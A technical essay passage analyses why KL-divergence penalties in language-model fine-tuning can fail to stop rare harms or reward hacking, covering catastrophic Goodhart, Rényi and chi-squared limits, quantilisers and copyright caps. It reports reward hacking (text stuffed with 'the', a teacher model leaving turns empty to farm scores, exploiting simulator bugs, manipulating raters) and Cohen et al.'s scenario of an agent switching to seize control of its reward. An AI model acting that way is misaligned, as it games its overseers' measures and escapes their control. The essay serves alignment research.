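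A limit applied to each prompt separately would close this gap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the one on Ra-DPO, defines its KL limit this way. With a limit of 0.1 nats for every prompt, the reply with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ could rise to 0.12% at most. The one-in-a-million reply could still rise to 1.2%, because that ceiling was already calculated for a single prompt.

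### Catastrophic Goodhart

How much a rare event matters depends on its size as well as its probability. Suppose a reply has a small probability p under the original model and changes the reward by r. Raising its probability as far as a KL budget of D allows changes the mean reward by roughly r × D / log(1/p). A KL limit therefore controls the mean as long as r grows no faster than log(1/p) as replies get rarer, which is the case for light tails. With a heavy tail, r grows faster than log(1/p), and a small budget no longer limits the mean.

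*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the most extreme form of this. If the reward distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target mean reward, however high, and any divergence budget above zero, however small, some distribution meets the target within the budget.

The construction is simple. Choose the gain c that you want in the mean reward, and a threshold t above c. Scale up the probability of all rewards above t, keeping their proportions, until they have a total probability of c/t. Scale everything else down to make room. Every reward above t is worth at least t, so this group adds at least (c/t) × t = c to the mean. (The exact gain is slightly different because the rewards above t already had some probability and the others lost some, but both corrections vanish as t grows.)

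The divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is now the reference model's probability of a reward above t. Raising t shrinks c/t and increases log(1/p). If the reward is heavy-tailed, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of t, so the product approaches zero. If the reward instead exceeds t with probability exp(−t), log(1/p) equals t and the product stays at c.

The table uses c = 10 and the two earlier example distributions. A draw from the heavy-tailed one exceeds x with probability 1/x², and a draw from the light-tailed one exceeds x with probability exp(−x).

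| Threshold t | Heavy-tailed probability of exceeding t | New probability, c/t | Divergence, heavy tail (nats) | Divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

In every row, the mean reward rises by about 20 for the heavy-tailed reward and 10 for the light-tailed one. The heavy-tailed policy in the last row differs from the reference model in only one reply out of 100 million, yet its mean reward is 11 times higher. For the light-tailed reward, a better policy than the one used here can achieve the same gain with a KL divergence of 7.6 nats, the minimum possible.

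With c fixed, the gain stays constant as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the mean grows without limit while the divergence still goes to zero. They take a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, and raise the probability of exceeding t to 1/t^0.8, slightly more than 1/t.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a second example of the same effect. A procedure draws n numbers from a distribution that exceeds x with probability exp(−x^θ), where θ is between 0 and 1, which makes the tail heavy. It then picks the largest number with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks one at random. The KL divergence here is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice depends on the numbers drawn. If ε shrinks like 1/log n, the mutual information stays bounded as n grows. But the expected value of the chosen number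 grows without limit, at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1), even though the procedure deliberately picks the largest number less and less often.

### From rewards to replies

A language model outputs text, not rewards, so Kwa and colleagues have to show that some policy produces the reward distribution they constructed. This is easy because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, and the reward depends only on the finished reply. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each reply by one factor if its reward is above t and by another if it isn't. Replies with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule the divergence between the new and original distributions over replies equals the divergence between the new and original distributions over rewards.

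The remaining step is to express the reweighted distribution as a token-by-token policy. After each opening, the policy's probability for a next token is the share of reweighted replies with that opening that continue with that token. Multiplying these probabilities along a reply gives the reply's probability under the reweighted distribution, so the policy exists, at least as a mathematical object.

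Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward for a reply into its true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity as the divergence goes to zero, while the true utility falls back to the reference model's level. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

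"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since the model ends up no worse than when it started. A LessWrong post that preceded the paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, describes the case that should worry a hospital. If true utility is heavy-tailed, a small divergence guarantees nothing about it, and it "could even go to minus infinity". The same construction works with a loss in place of a reward, so if losses are heavy-tailed under the reference model, no KL budget above zero limits the expected loss.

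### When the tails are light

Kwa and colleagues also prove results in favour of the penalty. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference model, bounding the divergence also bounds the quantity's mean, and the mean returns to its reference level as the divergence goes to zero.

Their other positive theorem concerns the best policy under a KL penalty. If the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy goes to infinity as the penalty weight b goes to zero. The reward is the sum of utility and error, so the factor exp(reward / b) in the formula for the best policy splits into exp(utility / b) × exp(error / b). Because utility and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect how the first shifts the distribution of utility, and the policy's true utility improves even though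 its error also increases a lot.

The contrast between heavy and light tails doesn't depend on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that samples from the reference model and keeps only replies whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true utility to the reference model's average. This happens because an extremely high score nearly always comes from one very large error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. If the errors have tails lighter than exponential, as normal errors do, the average true utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

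They tested this by simulating best-of-n sampling with n from 1 to 65,536. In most cases, utility varied twice as much as the error. With normal errors, true utility kept rising with n. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried. In five of them, the decline began at an n of around 100 to 1,000, or about 4 to 6 nats of KL divergence. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never produced any real improvement.

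Independence does a lot of work in these positive results, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate it. Their counterexample is a proxy whose errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, but occur only for replies of middling utility, between −1 and 1. The highest scores then all go to middling replies, so harder selection stops improving utility. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, the top of the middling range, but the conclusion is the same.)

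Dependence is also their main explanation for the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Their own tests suggest that reward models have light-tailed errors, and in that case independent errors would not have made the gold score fall. They suspect that the replies with the largest errors also have features that people dislike. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't.

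### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model built on Pythia 1.4B. They could not observe the errors directly, so they looked at the tail of the reward. A light-tailed reward nearly always means light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors would make the reward heavy-tailed too, unless a heavy tail in utility cancelled them out.

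For the first test, they scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's rewards looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's and one outlier that could point to a heavy tail. For the second test, they had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens and scored them with Starling. These rewards looked approximately normal. The second test is more relevant because a chat model is a much more realistic reference model than a random token generator.

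Sampling can't reach the far tail, where the theorem applies, so they also searched directly for high-reward text. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward and was developed to find text that breaks a model's safeguards. The best sequence it found had a reward of 2.24 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Llama's ordinary text had an average reward of −0.33.

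A policy that outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a divergence of 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7), or 13.35 nats. Its mean reward rises by 0.01 × 2.57, or about 0.026. If rewards are normally distributed, the same 13.35 nats can raise the mean by about five standard deviations. So for this reward model, the KL penalty makes rare exploits like this one a very inefficient way to raise reward.

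This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for those two reward models in 2024. But it covers only one search method and one medium-sized model, and Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out worse sequences among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to make rewards heavy-tailed artificially for their experiments.

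Training on real-world outcomes could be different. The LessWrong post lists financial returns and personal wealth as heavy-tailed quantities that someone might use as a reward. It also mentions agents that exploit bugs in a physics simulator to get values thousands of times higher than normal, and a model that might manipulate raters into entering an enormous number on an unbounded scale. The 2024 measurements become less informative as developers move from reward models to agents that earn rewards in an environment.

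### Whether training would arrive at such a policy

The theorem shows that policies with low divergence and high reward exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed reward and a fixed penalty weight, the objective has no maximum, and many different paths lead to ever-higher values. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit than divergence is to shrink to zero. If both grow, true utility might grow too.

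They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence. They argue from a toy model in which a policy can vary three things: the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits earn more reward but add to the divergence, so to stay under the cap the policy must either exploit less often or give up some quality. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, giving up quality loses less reward than exploiting less often, so the policy gives up quality. This argument is plausible but informal, and they present it as informal.

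They also trained Pythia 1B with a controller that adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL target of 0.5. The proxy reward was the score from a reward model, treated as the true utility, plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it produced replies stuffed with them, and the proxy reward passed one billion. So a KL controller doesn't necessarily prevent a collapse. But text like that is very improbable under the reference model, which suggests that the run had moved far from it. If so, the controller failed to keep the KL near its target, which is a different failure from the one in the theorem, where the policy barely diverges from the reference model.

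I think the best objection to the nearly invisible policy came from a reader of the LessWrong post. The reader argued that the model would have to produce some of the extreme replies during training to learn this policy, and that rewards large enough to change the policy would stand out as outliers. The post had called it potentially "impossible" to tell such a policy from the reference model by watching its behaviour. The reply accepted the objection and changed the word to "difficult". The remaining worry was about future training methods that optimise better or that people can't inspect.

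The same objection applies to the rare-event ceiling. InstructGPT's last step used about 31,000 prompts. At one reply per prompt, an event with p at one in a million has a 3% chance of appearing at all, so the reward would rarely reinforce it at the start of training. Shang and colleagues' analysis of improbable replies supports this conclusion. To approach its ceiling, the event would probably have to become more common indirectly, by sharing features with replies that the reward does reinforce. A harmful reply that is just a more confident version of a rewarded one shares such features, but random gibberish doesn't.

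Developers can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by using a bounded reward, for example by clipping all scores to a fixed range. The LessWrong post suggests limiting the likelihood ratio as an alternative. Clipping is easy to implement, and researchers have long used it when training agents on Atari games, where they clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. It works well when extreme scores are mistakes, but it introduces an error when they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses really are heavy-tailed. With a clipped reward, the agent has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

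## Stricter divergences and caps on the likelihood ratio

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a reply that becomes 10,000 times more common counts as only 9.2 in that average. Researchers who blame the choice of divergence would keep the reference model and the reward but replace KL with a measure that responds more strongly to large ratios.

### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence of order a, for a above 1, is

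D = log( average over the tuned model's replies of ratio^(a − 1) ) / (a − 1)

At order 2, the reply in the example above enters the average as 10,000 instead of 9.2. The divergence at this order equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the reference model's average of (ratio − 1)². As the order a falls to 1, the formula becomes the KL divergence. As a grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio on any reply. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), a standard reference, proves that the divergence never falls as the order rises. A limit of one nat at order 2 is therefore at least as strict as a limit of one nat on KL.

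The effect on a rare event follows from the definition. If the event's probability rises from p to q, it adds at least p × (q/p)^a to the reference model's average of ratio^a. A budget of D holds that average to exp((a − 1) × D). Solving for q gives

q ≤ (p × exp(D))^((a − 1)/a)

*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) proves this bound using a version of the divergence divided by its order. The bound is slightly loose. At order 2, Aigner-Horev and colleagues give the exact ceiling, which in terms of D is p + √((exp(D) − 1) × p × (1 − p)). The table shows exact ceilings for an event that the reference model produces once in a million replies.

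| Order | Budget of 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.033% | 0.13% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.0024% | 0.0066% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.00041% | 0.00098% | 3.2% |
| Infinite (largest ratio) | 0.00011% | 0.00027% | 2.2% |

A safer reference model also helps much more under higher-order Rényi divergences than under KL. With a KL limit of 1 nat, making the event a million times rarer in the reference model only about halves the upper bound on its probability after fine-tuning. The same change lowers the bound about a thousandfold with a limit on the order-2 divergence, and a millionfold with a cap on the largest likelihood ratio.

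But once the budget reaches log(1/p), which is 13.8 nats for this event, a divergence of any order allows a policy that always produces the event. If the policy samples from the original model conditioned on the event, the likelihood ratio is 1/p on every reply, so the divergence is log(1/p) at every order.

The rows of the table also don't describe equally useful models, because the same number of nats allows less change at a higher order. Suppose that at each of 500 positions the reference model is evenly split between two words, and the tuned model leans towards one of them. With a limit of 1 nat for the whole reply, KL lets the favoured word rise from 50% to 53.2% at every position, and the order-2 divergence lets it rise to 52.2%. A cap on the largest ratio allows only 50.1%, which leaves almost no room for training.

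If the tuned model instead gives the favoured word a 60% chance at every position, its KL divergence is 10 nats, or 0.02 nats per token, as in the earlier examples. Its order-2 divergence is about 20 nats, and its largest ratio is about 4 × 10³⁹, on the reply that takes the favoured word all 500 times. The bound from Dupuis and colleagues holds at every order at once, so a user may pick the order that gives the lowest ceiling. For the one-in-a-million event, the best order is about 1.17, which puts the ceiling on the event's probability at 74%, against 77% from KL. Measuring an already trained model with a stricter divergence may therefore gain almost nothing. The gain comes from holding the model to a stricter budget during training, which is harder when replies are long.

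### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) applies the chi-squared divergence to DPO to limit the effect of reward model errors, a concern largely separate from rare harms. A reward model learns from comparisons between replies that the reference model wrote, so it is accurate on average over those replies, but the tuned model writes different ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the tuned model's replies is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the reference model's. A small chi-squared divergence therefore ensures that much of the reward model's accuracy carries over to the tuned model's replies, while a small KL divergence does not ensure this.

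The new method, χPO, changes one line of DPO's code. DPO expresses a reply's reward as b × log(ratio) plus a constant, and χPO expresses it as b × (ratio + log(ratio)) plus a constant. The extra term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm comes from the KL penalty. χPO keeps the KL penalty because a pure chi-squared penalty can push a reply's probability to exactly zero, where the rearrangement behind DPO fails. Any positive weight on the KL penalty prevents this.

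In the earlier example of plain and flowery answers, the flowery share rose from 10% to 99.96% under a KL penalty with b = 0.1, but it rises only to 72% under the mixed penalty.

The mixed penalty also limits every ratio in the ideal policy. Ratios average 1 under the reference model, so some reply has a ratio of at most 1, and for that reply ratio + log(ratio) is at most 1. If rewards span a range R, this sum is at most R/b higher for any other reply, so no ratio is above 1 + R/b. Under KL, the limit is exp(R/b). With R = 1 and b = 0.05, the limit is 21 under the mixed penalty and about 485 million under KL.

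A limit of 21 on the likelihood ratio would be very useful to a hospital, since it would keep a one-in-a-million event to at most 21 in a million. But training only approximates the ideal policy. Huang and colleagues clip the difference in implied reward between the two replies in a training pair, which doesn't directly constrain replies that appear in no pair.

Huang and colleagues prove that the average true reward of a model trained with χPO falls short of any other policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the average likelihood ratio under the other policy. For a policy that always gives one reply of probability p, C is 1/p, so if that reply is one in a million, the bound becomes small only with well over a million comparisons. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward. The result also assumes that annotators' choices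 depend only on the difference between two replies' rewards. They show that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this form when the choices don't reflect a single underlying score of that kind. Reaching the √(C/n) rate also requires setting b according to C, which a developer doesn't know.

The amount of data DPO needs depends instead on the worst-covered policy it could have chosen. In one of the paper's examples, the reference model gives a decent reply, worth 0.5, half the time. It also has two rare replies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and gives each with probability 1/(2n). About 13.5% of the time, the comparisons contain neither rare reply, so the data doesn't show which is better and the fitted reward may favour the worthless one. If it does, with n at 10,000 and b at 0.01, the ideal DPO policy would give the worthless reply practically every time. The ideal χPO policy would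 give it 0.24% of the time, up from 0.005% in the reference model. A larger b would help DPO here, but in a more elaborate version of the example DPO fails at every b.

Their experiment had a model with a billion parameters summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging each summary against a baseline.

| Penalty weight b | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
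| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Unlike DPO, χPO doesn't collapse at the weak penalty. But at the standard setting in the first row, the difference between the two is within the margin of error, and no χPO run did significantly better than that DPO run. χPO seems to tolerate bad settings better than DPO, but its best results don't seem to be better. At the same b, χPO also stays closer to the reference model in KL, so part of the difference may come from a stronger penalty rather than from the penalty's shape. Like the earlier win rates, these numbers don't measure rare harms, and χPO gets information about harm only from the annotators' preferences.

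### Rényi limits and heavy-tailed rewards

Heavy tails are where a KL limit fails most completely, because a tiny budget permits an enormous mean reward. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on heavy-tailed rewards, replace the KL limit with a Rényi limit and work out the best policy under it:

best(y) = reference(y) × max(reward(y) − t, 0)^(1/(a − 1)) / Z

The threshold t depends on the budget, and replies that score below it get a probability of zero. Above it, the weight grows as a power of the reward's distance above t instead of exponentially. If one reply scores 100 times as far above the threshold as another, its weight is 100 times as large at order 2 but only 1.7 times as large at order 10. This slower growth limits the pull of extreme rewards. Zhang and colleagues credit the cut-off, but the cut-off removes low-scoring replies and doesn't restrain high-scoring ones.

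There is an exception when the budget is at least log(1/m), where m is the probability that the reference model gives a reply with the highest possible reward. The best policy then gives only those replies. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be rare, since a continuous reward usually has a single best reply. It could be common where a developer clips the reward, because many replies may then tie for the top score.

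Their main theorem bounds how far the mean reward can rise. It covers rewards whose chance of exceeding x falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where K sets the scale. A θ below 1 allows heavy tails. The rise is at most

K × ( 2^(1/θ) × (D + constant)^(1/θ) + 2 )

This is finite, so the mean can no longer be arbitrarily high at a fixed budget, but it isn't small. At order 2 with θ at 0.5, the constant is at least 9.1, and the bound allows a rise of about 412 × K at 1 nat. It still allows a rise of 335 × K at zero nats, where the two models are identical and the true rise is zero.

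The theorem does not cover power-law tails, such as the earlier 1/x² example, for any θ. Some of the most worrying quantities, such as financial losses, may have such tails.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a tighter and broader guarantee at order 2. If the order-2 divergence is D nats, the mean of any quantity can change by at most √(exp(D) − 1) times its standard deviation under the reference model. This limit is 1.31 standard deviations at 1 nat and 0.32 at 0.1 nats, and it shrinks to zero with the budget. The guarantee requires only a finite variance, which many power laws have. The 1/x² reward has infinite variance, so order 2 does not cover it, but any higher order does. In general, order a requires the reference model's average of |reward|^(a/(a − 1)) to be finite. A cap on the likelihood ratio requires only a finite mean.

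Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with GRPO, which samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A reward model with half a billion parameters supplied the proxy reward, and a larger one, not used in training, supplied a "gold" score. They made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. This preserves the ranking of replies, but at the eighth power a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained with orders 1 to 10 for up to 1,500 steps, keeping b fixed at 1, and evaluated on 128 held-out prompts.

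Under KL, the proxy score generally kept rising while the gold score rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, the gold score rose and levelled off. These findings rest on the shape of the curves, because the paper gives no table of final scores. A further test added heavy-tailed random noise to the reward, and the curves again stayed stable, but the paper describes these runs only for orders 2 to 10, so there is no KL curve for comparison.

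In the last experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 prompts and fed its token IDs directly into an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a different vocabulary. The policy could therefore earn high scores with strings that weren't language. Under KL, this reward model's score kept rising while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, the only other orders tested, both scores rose and flattened, and extreme rewards were less common.

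These results fit the theory, but they may have another explanation. Because the divergence never falls as the order rises, keeping b at 1 makes the penalty heavier at higher orders. The models trained at those orders may have done better because they changed less during fine-tuning. KL runs with larger values of b would separate the two explanations.

Divergences that are more sensitive to rare replies are also harder to estimate from ordinary samples. In the GRPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimated the divergence on just 16 prompts. Suppose that, for some prompt, the tuned model has raised the probability of one reply from one in a million to one in 1,000 and changed nothing else. The true order-2 divergence is 0.69 nats. In a sample of 128 replies from the tuned model, there is an 88% chance that this reply never appears, and the estimate is then about zero. If it appears once,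 its ratio of 1,000 dominates the average and the estimate jumps to about 2.2 nats. A cap on the largest ratio is even harder to check, because a sample can reveal a violation but can't rule one out.

### Capping the ratio by construction

A developer can avoid that estimate by choosing a procedure that can't exceed the cap. In the formula for the best policy under a Rényi limit, the exponent 1/(a − 1) falls to zero as the order a grows. The policy then gives the same boost to every reply above the threshold and none to those below it. Jessica Taylor reached this policy by a different route and called it a quantiliser. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the motivating problem with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

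A quantiliser ranks the reference model's replies by score and samples at random from the top share, keeping their relative probabilities. If the share is 1/M, each surviving reply becomes M times more probable. For any loss that is never negative,

expected loss ≤ M × the reference model's expected loss

The bound holds no matter how wrong the score is or how heavy the loss's tail is, as long as the reference model's expected loss is finite. The loss must also be nonnegative, so benefits can't be subtracted from it. If half the replies have a loss of 1 and half have a loss of −1, the reference mean is zero, but sampling only from the top-scoring half could give a mean of 1.

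Suppose the reference model gives a wrong dose once in 50,000 replies and the hospital will accept one in 10,000. It can set M to 5 and sample from the top fifth. (This assumes that the hospital knows the reference rate, and choosing M when it doesn't is a matter of calibration on data.)

A cap reduces the achievable reward. If scores are normally distributed, a policy that samples only from the top fifth averages 1.40 standard deviations above the reference mean. Its KL divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats, and the best possible gain with that much KL is 1.79 standard deviations, so the cap loses about a fifth of the gain. But it keeps wrong doses to at most 0.01%, while a KL limit of the same size allows up to 19%.

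The cap does far more harm when useful replies are rare. If the reference model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries, M = 5 lets the tuned model solve it at most once in 200. The cap limits rare insights as much as rare disasters, and developers often train models precisely to make rare successes common. I think this is a more serious objection than the average loss of reward.

Best-of-n sampling also caps the likelihood ratio, at n. With n = 16, its divergence is 1.84 nats at order 1, 2.11 at order 2 and 2.77 at infinite order, so the choice of order matters little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids the runaway rewards that a KL limit permits, at least for the tails their theorem covers. A quantiliser with the same cap (M = 16) gains more, 1.97 standard deviations under normal scores compared with 1.77 for best-of-16, because it raises the ratio to the full cap for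 all the best replies before raising the ratio for any others.

Both methods act on finished replies, so the cap doesn't grow with length. They require more computation, because the developer has to generate several replies for each one the user sees. Capping each token's ratio during training would require less computation at the time of use, but the caps multiply across tokens. In the 500-token example above, a cap of 1.2 per token allows a ratio of 4 × 10³⁹ for the reply. Caps also multiply across an agent's actions. If an agent takes ten actions and samples each from the top fifth of the reference model's options, the cap for the whole task is 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million.

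### A test case in copyright

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak use a cap to limit a different kind of rare event, the copying of copyrighted work. For each protected work, they define a "safe" model trained without access to it. A model is near access-free on a given prompt if its divergence from each of these safe models stays below a set limit. By default, they measure divergence with either KL or the log of the largest likelihood ratio.

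A cap on the largest likelihood ratio also caps the ratio for any event, including copying a long passage. Suppose the safe model would reproduce a 100-word passage with probability 10⁻¹³⁰, or about 5% per word. If the log ratio is capped at 2.9 nats, the fine-tuned model can be at most 18 times as likely to copy the passage, so copying remains practically impossible. A KL limit of 2.9 nats, however, is nearly enough to let the model reproduce the passage in 1% of its replies. To rule this out under KL, one would also need to know that the log ratio stays close to its average on almost every reply.

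They also show how to build such a model without estimating any ratio. They split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every reply the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For any work, at least one of the two models was trained without it, and the combined model's probability for a reply is at most that model's probability times the rescaling factor. The factor is 1.11 if the two models share 90% of their probability, and it grows as they diverge, which they tend to do on long replies.

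A cap on the likelihood ratio works well against copying because a model that has never seen a long passage is extremely unlikely to generate it, so copying stays unlikely even under a generous cap. But a wrong dose may be a single number with a probability of one in 50,000, so the same cap could let it become common.

Even for copying, the guarantee covers only one prompt at a time. According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. The definition doesn't protect against a user who sends many prompts, or against a single prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't cover. For example, if the likelihood ratio is capped at 20 for each prompt, the model can always supply a word that the safe model would supply 5% of the time. A user could then get a 100-word passage by asking for one word at a time, with each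 of the 100 prompts within the cap.

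## The view that the reference model is the weak point

All the limits so far use the reference model as their baseline. If that model gives a wrong dose once in 50,000 replies, a budget or a cap restricts how far fine-tuning can raise that rate. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question this baseline. They argue that people trust the behaviour of other people, which a reference model only imitates. Even an excellent imitation gives some probability to things those people would never do, and training on a reward can steer the model towards those things.

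### The demonstrator and the imitator

The demonstrator is the person or group whose behaviour a model learned to predict. That model is called the imitator, and it serves as the reference model in fine-tuning. Users only need to trust the demonstrator to avoid the outcomes they are worried about.

Training rewards an imitator for giving high probability to what the demonstrator did, which reduces KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator). The fine-tuning penalty then restrains KL(tuned ‖ imitator). A worried user would want a limit on KL(tuned ‖ demonstrator), but small values of the first two divergences don't provide one.

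Suppose a doctor never prescribes two particular drugs together, and an imitator trained on the doctor's records does so 0.5% of the time. The doctor's divergence from the imitator is log(1/0.995), or 0.005 nats, so by this measure the imitation is nearly perfect. If the tuned model is an exact copy of the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the doctor is infinite, because it sometimes prescribes the pair and the doctor never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that the tuned model's divergence from the doctor can be infinite however close both are to the imitator.

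Fine-tuning can make the error worse. By the rare-event bound, a budget of 1 nat lets that 0.5% rise to 30%.

### Waiting for something new

The drug example shows that such a gap is possible, and the main theorem shows that it always exists for an idealised imitator that reasons as carefully as possible. This imitator considers every computer program that might describe how the demonstrator acts. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so simple explanations count most at first. The imitator then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the demonstrator's past actions, and predicts the next action with the weighted average of their predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out exactly.

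Any one of these programs can be extended with an instruction to stop imitating and maximise the reward once a certain event has happened. If the instruction takes n bits, the longer program starts with at least 1/2ⁿ of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of training data from before then can change the ratio of their weights. Because this is true of every program on the imitator's list, programs that predict a switch to maximising reward hold at least 1/2ⁿ of the total weight when the event first happens.

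The imitator therefore gives any sequence of reward-maximising actions at least 1/2ⁿ of the probability a reward maximiser would give it. The likelihood ratio is then at most 2ⁿ, and the divergence at most n × log 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The theorem as printed has a bound of 1.44 nats per bit, which is looser than its proof requires.) A policy can copy the imitator with zero divergence until the event, then switch to maximising reward and stay within that total from then on.

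The n bits have to cover descriptions of the event, the reward, and how good a policy must be before the search for one can stop, as well as a fixed amount of code for the search itself. The description of the reward can be very short, such as "add up the rewards", and the event can be anything simple that has not happened yet.

More training data helps only by using up the simple events, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof treats reaching a new time step as an unprecedented event. Describing the arrival of step 2⁴⁰, for example, takes little more than the number 40. Between a million steps and a trillion, the description of the next power of two grows by only a bit or two. They also point to self-driving cars, which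 keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They fear that the agent will take control of whatever sets its reward. If that is the only way to keep the reward near its maximum, and the agent is clever enough to notice, the switch leads it to take control even though no human demonstrator would.

The theorem matters more for long-running agents than for single replies. A budget of 10 nats covers a switch of about 14 bits, which is less than two characters of ordinary text. A program that searches for the best policy surely needs more, though Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part small and give no figure. The long-running agent in the earlier example has a budget of 1,000 nats, which covers about 1,440 bits, or 180 characters of code.

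The KL limit applies to the worst case over everything the agent might observe, so averaging over prompts doesn't cause this failure. A stricter divergence doesn't prevent it either. The likelihood ratio stays below 2ⁿ, so the Rényi divergence of every order is at most 0.69 nats per bit, and a limit of that size permits the switch at any order. A tight cap on the likelihood ratio would still help. With the cap M at 5, the switch can be at most five times as probable as under the imitator.

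Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to total variation. Moving 1% of the probability to another action uses up the same amount of a total variation limit no matter how improbable that action was. They prove that the optimal policy under such a limit therefore makes only the actions with the highest expected reward more probable, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Under KL, the same increase uses up more of the limit when the action was improbable, and an action that the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero.

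### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. It served as the reference model for a policy that played a teacher in a chat, and it also wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each chat ended at 256 tokens.

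A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a heavier penalty kept the policy from learning at all. The researchers instead designed a network that keeps to a divergence budget for the whole chat, and they slowly raised the budget from zero to either 10 or 20 nats. They did three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned too little.

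The 20-nat teacher learned to leave its turns empty, and the student then tended to do the same. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Because empty turns are short, the teacher could collect many of these scores in one chat, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The 10-nat teacher shifted toward the same behavior with moderate success, but its budget was too small for the new spacing or for reliably empty turns.

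Much of the divergence came in the first few replies. By then silence had become the pattern of the chat, so the base model itself assigned a high probability to more silence, and continuing added almost no divergence. The policy in the theorem behaves similarly, because it diverges from the base model when it makes the switch and adds little divergence afterwards.

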